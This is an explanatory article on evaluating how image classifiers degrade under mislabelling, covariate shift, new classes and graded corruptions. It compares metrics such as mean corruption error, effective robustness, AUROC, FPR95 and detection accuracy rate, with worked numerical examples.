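# Measuring how image classifiers degrade under different types and degrees of hardness

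## What makes an image hard for a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on pictures with known labels, the training set, by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of right answers, on a test set of pictures not used in training. Some supermarket scales, for example, photograph the fruit on the tray and choose among perhaps ten labels, such as apple, banana and orange. A scale that gets 95 pictures in 100 right at the factory can do much worse in a shop. Steam may have fogged the lens, the shop may sell mangoes, which are not on the list, or somebody at the factory may have labeled a batch of pears "apple".

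Two probability distributions help distinguish these causes. Let X stand for an image and Y for its label. P(X) describes how often different images occur. For example, bananas lying on their side are common, while a banana pointing straight at the camera is rare. P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is for a given image, and for a clear picture of a banana it gives nearly all the probability to "banana". An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set and shows the same classes, which makes it in-distribution (ID). Data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung et al., 2020) defines a dataset shift as a difference in the joint distribution P(X, Y) between training and testing. Since P(X, Y) is the product of P(X) and P(Y|X), a dataset shift must change one or both of them.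 If P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, the shift is a covariate shift. The fogged lens is an example, because steam changes how a banana looks in the image but not its correct label.

### The H-CAT taxonomy

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) formally defines a set of hardness types and introduces the Hardness Characterization Analysis Toolkit (H-CAT), software that generates each type. The paper divides a training set into easy and hard samples and defines each hardness type by how the distribution of the hard samples differs from that of the easy ones. The three broad types are mislabelled, out-of-distribution (OOD) and atypical samples.

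Mislabelling leaves the image alone and replaces its true label with a wrong one. P(X) therefore stays the same and P(Y|X) changes. The subtypes differ in how the wrong label comes about. With k classes, a true label Y = i and a recorded label Y* = j, where i and j differ, the formulas are:

- Uniform: P(Y* = j | Y = i) = 1/(k − 1)
- Asymmetric: P(Y* = j | Y = i) = p_ij
- Instance-dependent: P(Y* = j | Y = i, X = x) = p_ij(x)

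The uniform formula applies to a sample that the experimenter has already picked for mislabelling, and it spreads the probability evenly over all wrong labels. If the experimenter picks a fraction p of the samples, each particular wrong label has an overall probability of p/(k − 1). With ten kinds of fruit and p = 0.2, an apple is labelled "banana" about 2.2% of the time, and "pear" just as often. Asymmetric noise uses a table with a probability for each pair of classes, so apples can be mislabelled as pears far more often than as bananas. For labels with a natural order, H-CAT also has an "adjacent" variant, in which the digit 3 is labelled 2 or 4. Under instance-dependent noise, the probabilities also vary with the image, so a green, slightly elongated apple is more likely to be labelled "pear" than a round red one. Human annotators' errors tend to be instance-dependent, but Seedat and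 colleagues found that most earlier work on hard samples had used uniform noise.

In H-CAT, OOD samples have a changed image but keep their original label. P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, and the hard images lie outside the support of the original P(X), meaning the original source would never produce them. Seedat and colleagues call the shift near if the distance between the new and old image distributions is above zero but at most some bound ε, and far if it is much larger than ε. They don't specify the distance measure or the value of ε, so the definition ranks the two subtypes but can't be used to classify a new dataset as near or far. The assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same also fits the far subtype poorly, because when a photograph of a cat replaces a handwritten 3 and keeps its label, there is no correct digit for the photograph.

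Atypical samples are rare but valid members of the original distribution, like the banana that points at the camera. Here too the hard images have a different P(X) from the easy ones, but they stay inside the support, with a small but nonzero probability. Seedat and colleagues treat OOD samples as likely errors and candidates for removal, whereas atypical samples should be kept and may call for collecting more like them. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, similarly separates hard samples from OOD samples. It places hard samples in the tail of the training distribution, where extra data or heavier weighting often helps.

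H-CAT creates these types from clean data, mainly from two standard datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, dog and truck. Fewer than 0.5% of the labels in each dataset are wrong. Seedat and colleagues ruled out ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because more than 5% of its labels are wrong, and errors they had not introduced would interfere with a controlled experiment.

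| Hardness type | H-CAT's name | Image recipe | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, uniform | Uniform mislabelling | Draw any other class with equal probability | The label for a given image |
| Wrong label, asymmetric | Asymmetric mislabelling | Draw the wrong class with unequal probabilities, set by a Dirichlet distribution | The label for a given image |
| Wrong label, instance-dependent | Instance mislabelling | Use likely confusions: a 1 becomes a 7, an automobile becomes a truck | The label for a given image |
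| Covariate shift | Near OOD, covariate | Add Gaussian noise | The images |
| Domain change | Near OOD, domain | Alter the photographic texture with edge detection and a median filter | The images |
| New class, unrelated | Far OOD | Put CIFAR-10 images into MNIST, or MNIST images into CIFAR-10 | The images, which now fit no class on the list |
| Atypical view | Atypical, crop or zoom | Shift the image so that part of it falls outside the frame, or magnify it twofold | The images, in principle within the original range |

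A Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to draw a random set of probabilities that add up to one. Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel. A median filter smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood.

Two of the recipes do not match their definitions. The tutorial code in the paper's appendix implements instance-dependent noise as a fixed table of class-to-class rules, in which a 3 becomes an 8 and a 7 becomes a 1 or a 2. The table treats every 3 the same however it looks, which is asymmetric noise by the formulas above. It also maps 0 and 4 to themselves, so if it is applied as it stands, a supposedly mislabelled 4 keeps its correct label. Noise that depends on the image requires a p_ij(x) that uses the image.

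The other doubtful case is the atypical view. Crop and zoom are programmatic transformations, like added noise, so their results may fall outside the support of P(X). At mild settings, they plausibly stay inside it. In a side experiment, however, Seedat and colleagues shifted images by up to 20 pixels and zoomed in by up to ten times. The largest shift moves most of a 28-pixel digit out of place, and the largest zoom leaves a patch about three pixels wide, which no ordinary collection of digits would contain. At a strong enough setting, an atypical view becomes a covariate shift, and perhaps a picture without any recognisable class.

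### Two meanings of near OOD

H-CAT counts an apple photographed through a fogged lens as near out-of-distribution (OOD), and its correct label is still "apple". In research on OOD detection, which deals with flagging images whose class the classifier never learned, a near-OOD image would be one of a quince, which resembles the apples and pears the classifier knows but fits none of its labels. The classifier should therefore label a near-OOD image in H-CAT's sense but decline to label one in the OOD-detection sense.

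Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) follow the second convention in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a broad benchmark for OOD detection. They count a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" is among the classes, and call it "covariate-shifted ID". For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, their near group contains other objects, such as bottles and apples, and their far group contains digits, textures and scenes. MNIST digits are therefore far OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier under both conventions, which conflict only over the word "near". Zhang and colleagues also define "near" in two ways themselves. They grouped the datasets for CIFAR-10 by image content, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so there they grouped the datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Low detection scores on ImageNet's near group therefore partly reflect how the group was chosen.

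The confusion is older than H-CAT. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) observed that researchers agreed that images of new classes were OOD but disagreed about covariate-shifted images. Some evaluations left these images out, and others counted them as OOD, a practice that *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces to Generalized ODIN, a detection method from 2020. Yang and colleagues proposed four groups. In their medical benchmark, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, which are ID. Chest X-rays from other hospitals are covariate-shifted ID, X-rays of bones are near OOD, and pictures of digits or everyday objects are far OOD. Seedat and colleagues cite this work in support of their own near OOD category, although a noisy chest X-ray would be covariate-shifted ID under Yang and colleagues' scheme. They also cite *Exploring Covariate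 and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), which treats changes in appearance and changes in concept as separate dimensions and describes near-OOD datasets as usually similar to the training data in both meaning and style.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates distribution shift into two independent axes: semantic shift, where the image shows a new category, and covariate shift, where anything else about the image changes. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a classifier that was never trained on bicycles, while familiar objects at night are a covariate shift for a classifier trained on daytime images. In these terms, the step from near to far out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets often involves both axes at once. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD datasets as having only new classes, and far-OOD datasets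 as also having a strong change in appearance. A detector can then reject a far-OOD image because it looks different, without using any information about its class.

The least confusing usage reserves "near OOD" and "far OOD" for images whose true class is not on the classifier's list. The images that H-CAT calls near OOD then count as domain change if they come from another style, place, time or source, and as covariate shift otherwise. The term "OOD" on its own needs a note saying whether the appearance or the class is new.

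### Hard to learn from, hard to recognise

The effect of a hard sample depends on whether it is in the training set or the test set. A pear labelled "apple" pushes the classifier towards a wrong rule during training, but in the test set it only distorts the measurement, because the right answer counts as an error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports wrong labels on 32% of 301 checked pictures from ImageNet-Hard, a test set of difficult images. A classifier that always named the true class would score only about 68% on those pictures.

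Adding noise to test images lowers a classifier's accuracy, so it can be used to measure how much noise the classifier tolerates. Adding noise to training images may help, since Djolonga and colleagues note that training on suitably altered copies of images can improve performance on noisy ones. An image that fits none of the classifier's categories, such as a mango, will necessarily have a wrong label if it is in the training set. If it is in the test set, accuracy cannot score it because there is no right answer.

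Seedat and colleagues built H-CAT to test methods that find hard training samples, not to rank classifiers. The toolkit plants hard samples in a training set, trains a network (LeNet or the larger ResNet-18), uses 13 methods to score the hardness of every sample, and checks how well the scores identify the planted ones. A good result shows that a scoring method works, but not whether ResNet-18 classifies noisy digits better than LeNet. Seedat and colleagues also note that neither the methods nor the toolkit can identify which type of hardness a dataset contains.

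To compare classifiers, an evaluator has to hold the data fixed and vary the classifier. For covariate shifts, domain changes and atypical views, the evaluator trains each classifier on unaltered images and tests it on altered ones. For wrong labels, the evaluator adds them to the training set and keeps the test labels clean. Images from new classes appear only at test time, and the evaluator measures detection instead of accuracy. For the other types, the basic score is the one Djolonga and colleagues use, P_test(Y = f(X)), the probability that the classifier's answer f(X) matches the label Y on the shifted data.

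Existing hard test sets do not always fit one type of hardness. Djolonga and colleagues point to ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in unusual poses among clutter. It can be unclear which object the label should name, so P(Y|X) itself becomes uncertain. ImageNet-A consists of natural pictures that ResNet models get wrong, so its hardness depends partly on those models, and a comparison that includes them is biased against them.

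### Severity and hard share

Hardness also varies in degree, in two ways. Severity is how strongly a sample has changed, measured on a stated scale. Hard share is the fraction of samples in the dataset that are hard in a given way. For the scale in the shop, severity is the thickness of the steam on the lens, and hard share is the fraction of customers who use it while the lens is fogged.

H-CAT's main experiments vary the proportion of samples perturbed, which is a setting described on the code page, *Hardness Characterization Analysis Toolkit (H-CAT)*. Seedat and colleagues ran most types of hardness at proportions from 0.1 to 0.5 but stopped at 0.25 for far OOD and atypical samples, reasoning that a view making up half of the data is no longer atypical. They varied severity less, comparing two levels each for noise (standard deviation 0.5 and 2), zoom (2 and 10 times) and crop (5 and 20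 pixels), and the hardness scores rose with severity throughout. The noise levels can be interpreted only if the pixel scale is known, because noise with a standard deviation of 2 is almost invisible on pixel values from 0 to 255 but obscures the picture on values from 0 to 1.

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between the two amounts. For a trained classifier and a test set with hard share p and severity s, overall accuracy is

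A = (1 − p) · A_easy + p · A_hard(s).

Two classifiers can have the same overall accuracy even if one is much more accurate on hard images. Suppose both score 95% on easy images. If the first scores 70% on hard images and these make up 20% of its test set, its overall accuracy is 90%. If the second scores 85% on hard images and these make up half of its test set, its overall accuracy is also 90%. A report should therefore give accuracy on hard images separately at each severity, and use the share of hard images only to estimate how the system will perform in a particular place. The effect of hard images in the training set can't be calculated as a weighted average in this way, because each added hard image can change the classifier and therefore its predictions on all the easy images.

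Hard share and severity do not suit every type of hardness equally well. A recorded label is either right or wrong, so wrong labels have a hard share (usually called the noise rate) but no obvious severity, although confusing a pear with an apple is more plausible than confusing it with a banana. For new-class images, distance from the known classes, from near to far, takes the place of severity. Atypical views can be varied in very fine steps if the images are synthetic. Djolonga and colleagues pasted 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varied the object's size from 1% to 100% of the image area in steps of one percentage point, its position over a grid of 441 points, and its rotation in steps of 20 degrees. Each step has a known value, so an evaluator can see at what size or angle a classifier begins to fail.

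## Choosing a measure for each type of hardness

Accuracy applies only to test images whose true class is one of the classifier's classes, so images from new classes need detection measures instead. The following table gives the main measure for each type of hardness.

| Hardness type | Right answer on the list? | Main measure | What the evaluator varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Accuracy on the shifted images | Severity |
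| Domain change | Yes | Accuracy on the new domain, compared with what ID accuracy predicts | Style, place, time or source |
| Atypical view | Yes | Accuracy on the atypical images | Size, angle or position |
| New class | No | AUROC and FPR95, with ID accuracy beside them | Distance from the known classes |
| Wrong training labels | Yes, in a clean test set | Accuracy on clean test labels | Noise rate |

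A simple formula gives the distortion that wrong test labels cause. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is a, and a fraction p of the test labels have changed at random to one of the other k − 1 classes. If these changes have nothing to do with the classifier's own errors, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − p) + (1 − a) · p/(k − 1).

The first term covers correct predictions on images whose labels are intact, and the second covers wrong predictions that happen to match a wrong label. With ten classes and p = 0.2, true accuracies of 95% and 85% are measured as 76.1% and 68.3%, so a lead of 10 points shrinks to 7.8. Uniform noise preserves the ranking of classifiers, but asymmetric noise can reverse it. If many pears are labelled "apple" in both the training and test sets, a classifier that has learned this mistake will match more test labels than one that recognises pears.

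### Drop, mean and slope

For images with a right answer, let A₀ be a classifier's accuracy on ID images and A_s its accuracy at severity s. The accuracy drop at that severity is A₀ − A_s, in percentage points. With five severity levels, the evaluator can also average the five accuracies, or fit a straight line through them by least squares. The slope of that line, in points per level, is

(−2A₁ − A₂ + A₄ + 2A₅) / 10.

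These numbers can rank two classifiers differently, as in this invented example in which both were tested on the same images (all figures are percentages except the slope).

| Classifier | ID | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean of levels 1–5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 90 | 86 | 79 | 68 | 54 | 75.4 | −9.0 |
| B | 88 | 86 | 83 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 77.0 | −5.1 |

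A leads on ID images and at levels 1 to 3, and B leads at levels 4 and 5. B has the higher mean, mostly because of its 12-point lead at level 5. B also has the smaller average drop, 11.0 points against 16.6.

Whether B is the better choice depends on how often each severity occurs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the real world. A plain mean over five levels treats all five as equally common. Suppose instead that 60% of a shop's pictures are clear and that 20%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% fall at levels 1 to 5. A would then be right 88.9% of the time and B 85.7%. B would be right more often in a shop where the lens is usually thick with steam.

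The slope treats the step from level 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the levels are usually just settings that somebody chose. It also hides any curvature. A loses 4, 7, 11 and then 14 points from one level to the next, and its fitted line passes through 93.4% at level 1, which is higher than its accuracy on unaltered images. The slope can summarize a roughly straight curve, but it can't replace the five accuracies.

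Each accuracy also carries sampling error. For an accuracy A measured on n images, an approximate 95% interval is

A ± 1.96 · √(A(1 − A)/n).

An accuracy of 79% on 2,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 points either way, or 77.2% to 80.8%, so A's one-point lead at level 3 could be chance. Since both classifiers saw the same images, a sharper test uses only the images that one classified correctly and the other did not. If these made up 10% of the 2,000, the interval for the difference would be about 1.4 points either way, still too wide to settle which classifier is better at level 3. The means need a further precaution, because 2,000 photographs at five severities are not 10,000 independent images. An evaluator can get a valid interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of the photographs, keeping the five versions of each one together.

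### Mean corruption error

Fog at level 3 may be much harder than extra brightness at level 3, so an average over several kinds of change mixes unequal things. Hendrycks and Dietterich faced this problem with ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and pixelation, to ImageNet photographs at five severities. They divide a classifier's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If E_s,c is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error of a classifier f is

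CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet).

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. The relative form first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s [E_s,c(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σ_s [E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)].

The two forms can give opposite results for the same model. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, has a clean error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE is 76.7%, clearly better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse. On pixelated images, for example, AlexNet's average error is 71.8% and ResNet-50's works out to about 55%, which gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 77%. But ResNet-50's error rises by about 31 points from clean to pixelated images, while AlexNet's rises by only 28, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 111%.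 The plain error is the one to use when choosing a model for pixelated images, and the relative error is for studying how much pixelation raises a model's error.

The reference classifier sets the weight of each corruption in the mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do as the reference, but this holds only for ranking classifiers on a single corruption, where every classifier's error is divided by the same number. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, so one extra point of error on the brightness images adds about 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one on the impulse noise images. The relative form is even more sensitive to the reference. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, and because this small number is the divisor, SqueezeNet, a compact network with nearly the same clean error, has a relative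 corruption error of 229% on JPEG compression. Anyone reporting an mCE should therefore also report the error rates used to compute it.

### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

The raw drop in accuracy can make a useless classifier look robust. A classifier that guesses at random among ten fruits scores 10% on both clear and foggy images, so its drop is zero. Ranking models by accuracy on shifted images avoids this problem but mixes robustness with general skill. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, even though the second is still one point more accurate on the shifted images.

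One way to adjust for ID accuracy is to divide accuracy under the shift by it. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) counts a classifier as robust if it has high ID accuracy and keeps at least 90% of it under the shift. Averaged over the five severities, A keeps 82.0% and B 87.5%, so neither passes. The ratio still favours models that start lower. In the paper's results for natural shifts, a large version of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, keeps 93.8% of its 75.5% ImageNet accuracy, while EfficientNet-L2, trained without captions, keeps 80.7% of its 88.3%. Both therefore score roughly 71% on shifted images, but only CLIP passes.

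A better adjustment is to estimate how much accuracy an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would keep. This is possible because accuracy on shifted data often follows ID accuracy closely, a regularity known as accuracy on the line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on ID and shifted images. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ID accuracy, with 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. These are an exact counterpart of the approximate interval above and also work near 0% and 100%.

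Miller and colleagues rescaled both axes with the probit or logit function, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points then lay almost exactly on a straight line. For CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made by imitating how CIFAR-10 was created, the fit over 1,060 models had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect line. For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the R² was 0.990. Longer training, more training images of the same kind and different model settings moved models along the line but not off it.

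Miller and colleagues also show how such a line can arise in a simplified two-class problem. The images of each class form a Gaussian cloud with spread σ, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. In very high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ and barely changes accuracy, which becomes about Φ(αm/γ). The factor α/γ is the same for every linear classifier trained without knowledge of the shift, so the models fall on a line with slope α/γ on probit axes, which plot Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 92% ID accuracy falls to about 84%, and one with 88% falls to about 79%.

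In this simplified problem, the linear relationship fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. That may explain a prominent exception, Gaussian noise, which H-CAT also uses to create covariate shift. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise in all directions to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² was 0.93. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with nuisance features can make the correlation negative. An evaluator should plot the points before assuming a linear relationship.

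Where the line does hold, effective robustness is the vertical distance from it. Taori and colleagues define it for a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the baseline that they fit to models without any special robustness training. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline as

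logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).

Suppose a baseline fitted to other models' mean accuracy over the five severities has w = 1 and b = −1.2 (again invented). It predicts 77.6% for A and 68.8% for B. A's accuracy is 75.4%, so its effective robustness is −2.2 points, while B's 77.0% gives +8.2. Raw drops mislead because they depend on ID accuracy even among models that fall exactly on the baseline. Such a model would lose 29 points if its ID accuracy were 60% and about 2 if it were 99%, but its effective robustness would be zero in both cases.

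Two classifiers are too few to fit a baseline. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard ImageNet models. An evaluator with fewer models can train the same network on subsets of the training data, as Shi and colleagues did to get a wide range of accuracies.

Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), the change in accuracy on shifted data when a robustness method turns model f into f′. They tested adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to fool them, on video frames. Each model was scored on its worst frame among several similar ones. On one of the two video sets, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Relative robustness for the ResNet-50 models averaged −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate on these frames than a ResNet-50 with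 standard training.

The choice of ID test set is a further trap, because models trained on different data have no common one. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used a re-collected ImageNet test set as the shifted data. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC models mostly looked more robust. With a YFCC test set, the ImageNet models did. In each case, the models tested away from their own training data had a lower ID accuracy, hence a lower prediction to beat. The remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both ID accuracies at once:

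logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b.

In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points with one ID test set and 0.6 with two. Using two test sets also reduced the average prediction error over all 148 models from 2.2 points to just under 1. Claims that caption-trained models are unusually robust therefore need to be checked against a test set drawn from the models' own training source.

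### AUROC and FPR95

For new-class images, the evaluator needs a detector that gives each image x a score u(x) for how unusual it is. A simple detector takes the classifier's probabilities for all its classes and treats an image as unusual if the largest one is low. AUROC compares the scores of random pairs, one new-class image and one ID image:

AUROC = P(u(x_new) > u(x_ID)) + ½ · P(u(x_new) = u(x_ID)).

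AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. A detector that guesses scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. A detector in use has to apply a single threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at one. The evaluator picks the threshold t at which 95% of ID images have u(x) ≤ t and are accepted. FPR95 is the share of new-class images that are also accepted, so lower is better.

A detector can have a good AUROC and a terrible FPR95. Suppose it is tested on 100 pictures of known fruit and 100 of mangoes. Ninety of the known fruit look less unusual to the detector than every mango, and the other ten, perhaps bruised or oddly lit, look more unusual than every mango. The AUROC is 90%. But a threshold that accepts 95 of the known fruit has to accept five of those ten, and therefore every mango, so the FPR95 is 100%. Reporting both figures helps reveal such a group of unusual ID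 images.

Neither figure depends on how common new classes are, so results can be compared between test sets, but they are a poor guide to daily use. If 10 of a shop's 1,000 customers bring mangoes and FPR95 is 20%, the scale rejects 8 mangoes and about 50 pieces of fruit it should have recognised, so about six in seven rejections are mistakes.

A more basic objection, from Spratling (2023) in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, is that both measures ignore the labels a system gives to accepted images. A system could reject every mango and nothing else, label the remaining images at random and still get a top score. Reporting ordinary ID accuracy as well only partly fixes this, because researchers usually compute it without rejecting any images. An FPR95 threshold set on ID images alone is the same for every new-class dataset,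 so Spratling's complaint that FPR95 involves a separate threshold for each one needn't apply. His complaint that some researchers tune a detector's other settings separately on each new-class dataset is stronger, because nobody can do this for fruit that hasn't yet appeared.

### One metric for every type of data

Spratling uses a single measure, the detection accuracy rate (DAR), for images with and without a right label. He adapts it from an error rate by Zhu and colleagues. DAR is the share of images that the system handles correctly, either by accepting an image and giving it the right label or by rejecting an image that it would have labelled wrongly. Any label for a new-class image would be wrong, so rejecting one always counts as correct. Spratling applies one threshold to all the data, set so that the system accepts 95% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

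His benchmark averages DAR over five types of data with equal weight. The types are clean images, corrupted images, images of new classes, adversarial images (which have tiny changes computed to fool the classifier) and unrecognisable images such as scrambled pixels. The following table gives his results, in per cent, for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways. PixMix is a method of altering the training images.

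| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | New class | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| With added noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 |

Testing this broadly reveals weaknesses that specialised tests miss. Adversarial training greatly improves results on adversarial images, but the network then accepts most pictures of scrambled pixels and random blobs as real objects. Spratling found the same fault in a CIFAR-100 model that mishandled about 94% of unrecognisable images despite topping a public ranking for adversarial robustness. A common unit also lets researchers compare such gains and losses directly, whereas an average of accuracies and AUROCs would have no clear meaning.

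The mean is much less informative. Standard training and training with added noise have means within 0.6 points of each other, although the first is 23 points better on new classes and the second is 26 points better on adversarial images. This near-tie also depends on which five types of data Spratling included. Standard training averages 82.9% and training with noise 75.4% over the three types that Zhu and colleagues used (clean, corrupted and new-class images), so someone with no reason to expect adversarial attacks would clearly prefer standard training.

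The threshold also affects the results. Spratling repeated the test with a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly labelled clean images and concluded that the rankings were similar. PixMix still ranks first, but training with noise overtakes standard training (50.9% to 48.1%), and standard training's score on new classes falls from 74.6% to 39.0%.

DAR figures are also easy to misread next to older measures. On the three new-class datasets, the standard network has an AUROC of 89% to 96% but a DAR of only 74.6%. Spratling takes gaps like this as evidence that existing metrics grossly overestimate real performance. Part of the gap arises because AUROC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, while DAR is the share of images handled correctly at one threshold. On corrupted images, the standard network's DAR (80.9%) is higher than its accuracy (74.6%) because DAR counts a rejection as correct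 when the network would have misclassified the image.

Because DAR gives credit for rejecting images the classifier would have mislabeled, it is unsuitable as the only measure in a graded test. If fog is so thick that a classifier would mislabel 90% of the images, rejecting every image yields a DAR of 90%, possibly higher than under moderate fog. DAR can therefore rise as the images get worse. An evaluator who lets the system reject images should plot both the share it rejects and its accuracy on the rest against severity.

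## Testing image changes at graded strengths

A graded test applies one change to the same pictures at several strengths and measures accuracy at each. To test the fruit scale against steam, an evaluator could take 2,000 clear photographs, add fog to each at five densities, and run every candidate classifier on the originals and the foggy copies, 12,000 images in all. The method works for any covariate shift whose strength the evaluator can set.

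### Building the test

The evaluator should first choose changes from several families, including any the system will meet in use, because correcting one kind of fault can make another worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran images through a denoising program before a ResNet-50 classified them, the network's mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the program removed fine detail from images with other faults. Tests that cover only noise, blur and weather can still miss other weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are highly sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling, such as resizing.

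A test with five strength levels can't separate classifiers if they all score 98% at every level, or all guess at every level. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a test set for models trained on huge web collections, follows a convention from experiments on human vision in which the weakest level is nearly effortless, the strongest pushes accuracy down to chance, and accuracy declines gradually in between. The evaluator should record the settings for each level, such as the standard deviation of the noise and the pixel scale, because level numbers aren't comparable between tests.

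The test also needs a level zero, made up of unaltered images that otherwise go through the same processing as the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their altered images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage. Comparing it with a clean picture compressed in the same way isolates the effect of the noise.

The evaluator then checks that people still recognise the class, since a covariate shift must leave the correct label unchanged. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest level of a standard corruption test because it often hides the object. In a proper check, people who have not seen the clear version pick a class from the list. Li and colleagues showed 19 people each distorted image for 2.5 seconds, gave them 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons, and collected 11,400 answers. A smaller check can be enough to detect images whose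 class is no longer recognisable. If people recognise all of 300 random images at one level, the true share of unrecognisable images at that level is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

An image that people can't classify may still contain information about its class. Li and colleagues further trained a large network on images with their own distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures broken into bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. They think it probably used cues that people don't. The human check therefore shows whether it is fair to expect a classifier to give the correct label, while further training shows whether the image still contains any usable signal.

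Every classifier should be tested on identical files, so that the random noise or fog added to a given photograph is the same for all of them. Li and colleagues used 4,368 photographs for each distortion and level, enough to make a 3-point difference between models statistically significant. For each classifier and each change, the results should be plotted as a curve of accuracy from level zero upwards, with 95% intervals and human accuracy for comparison. A buyer can then read off the level at which a classifier drops below an acceptable accuracy. If a shop needs 70%, classifier A from the earlier example is good enough up to level 3 and classifier B up to level 4.

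### ImageNet-C and MNIST-C

The usual form of the test comes from ImageNet-C, whose 15 corruptions at five severities give each of ImageNet's validation photographs 75 altered versions.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

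Most of the corruptions imitate a physical cause. For example, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and zoom blur from a camera moving quickly towards an object. Some also vary within a severity level, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made smaller versions of the benchmark, including one for CIFAR-10, and supplied four extra corruptions for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

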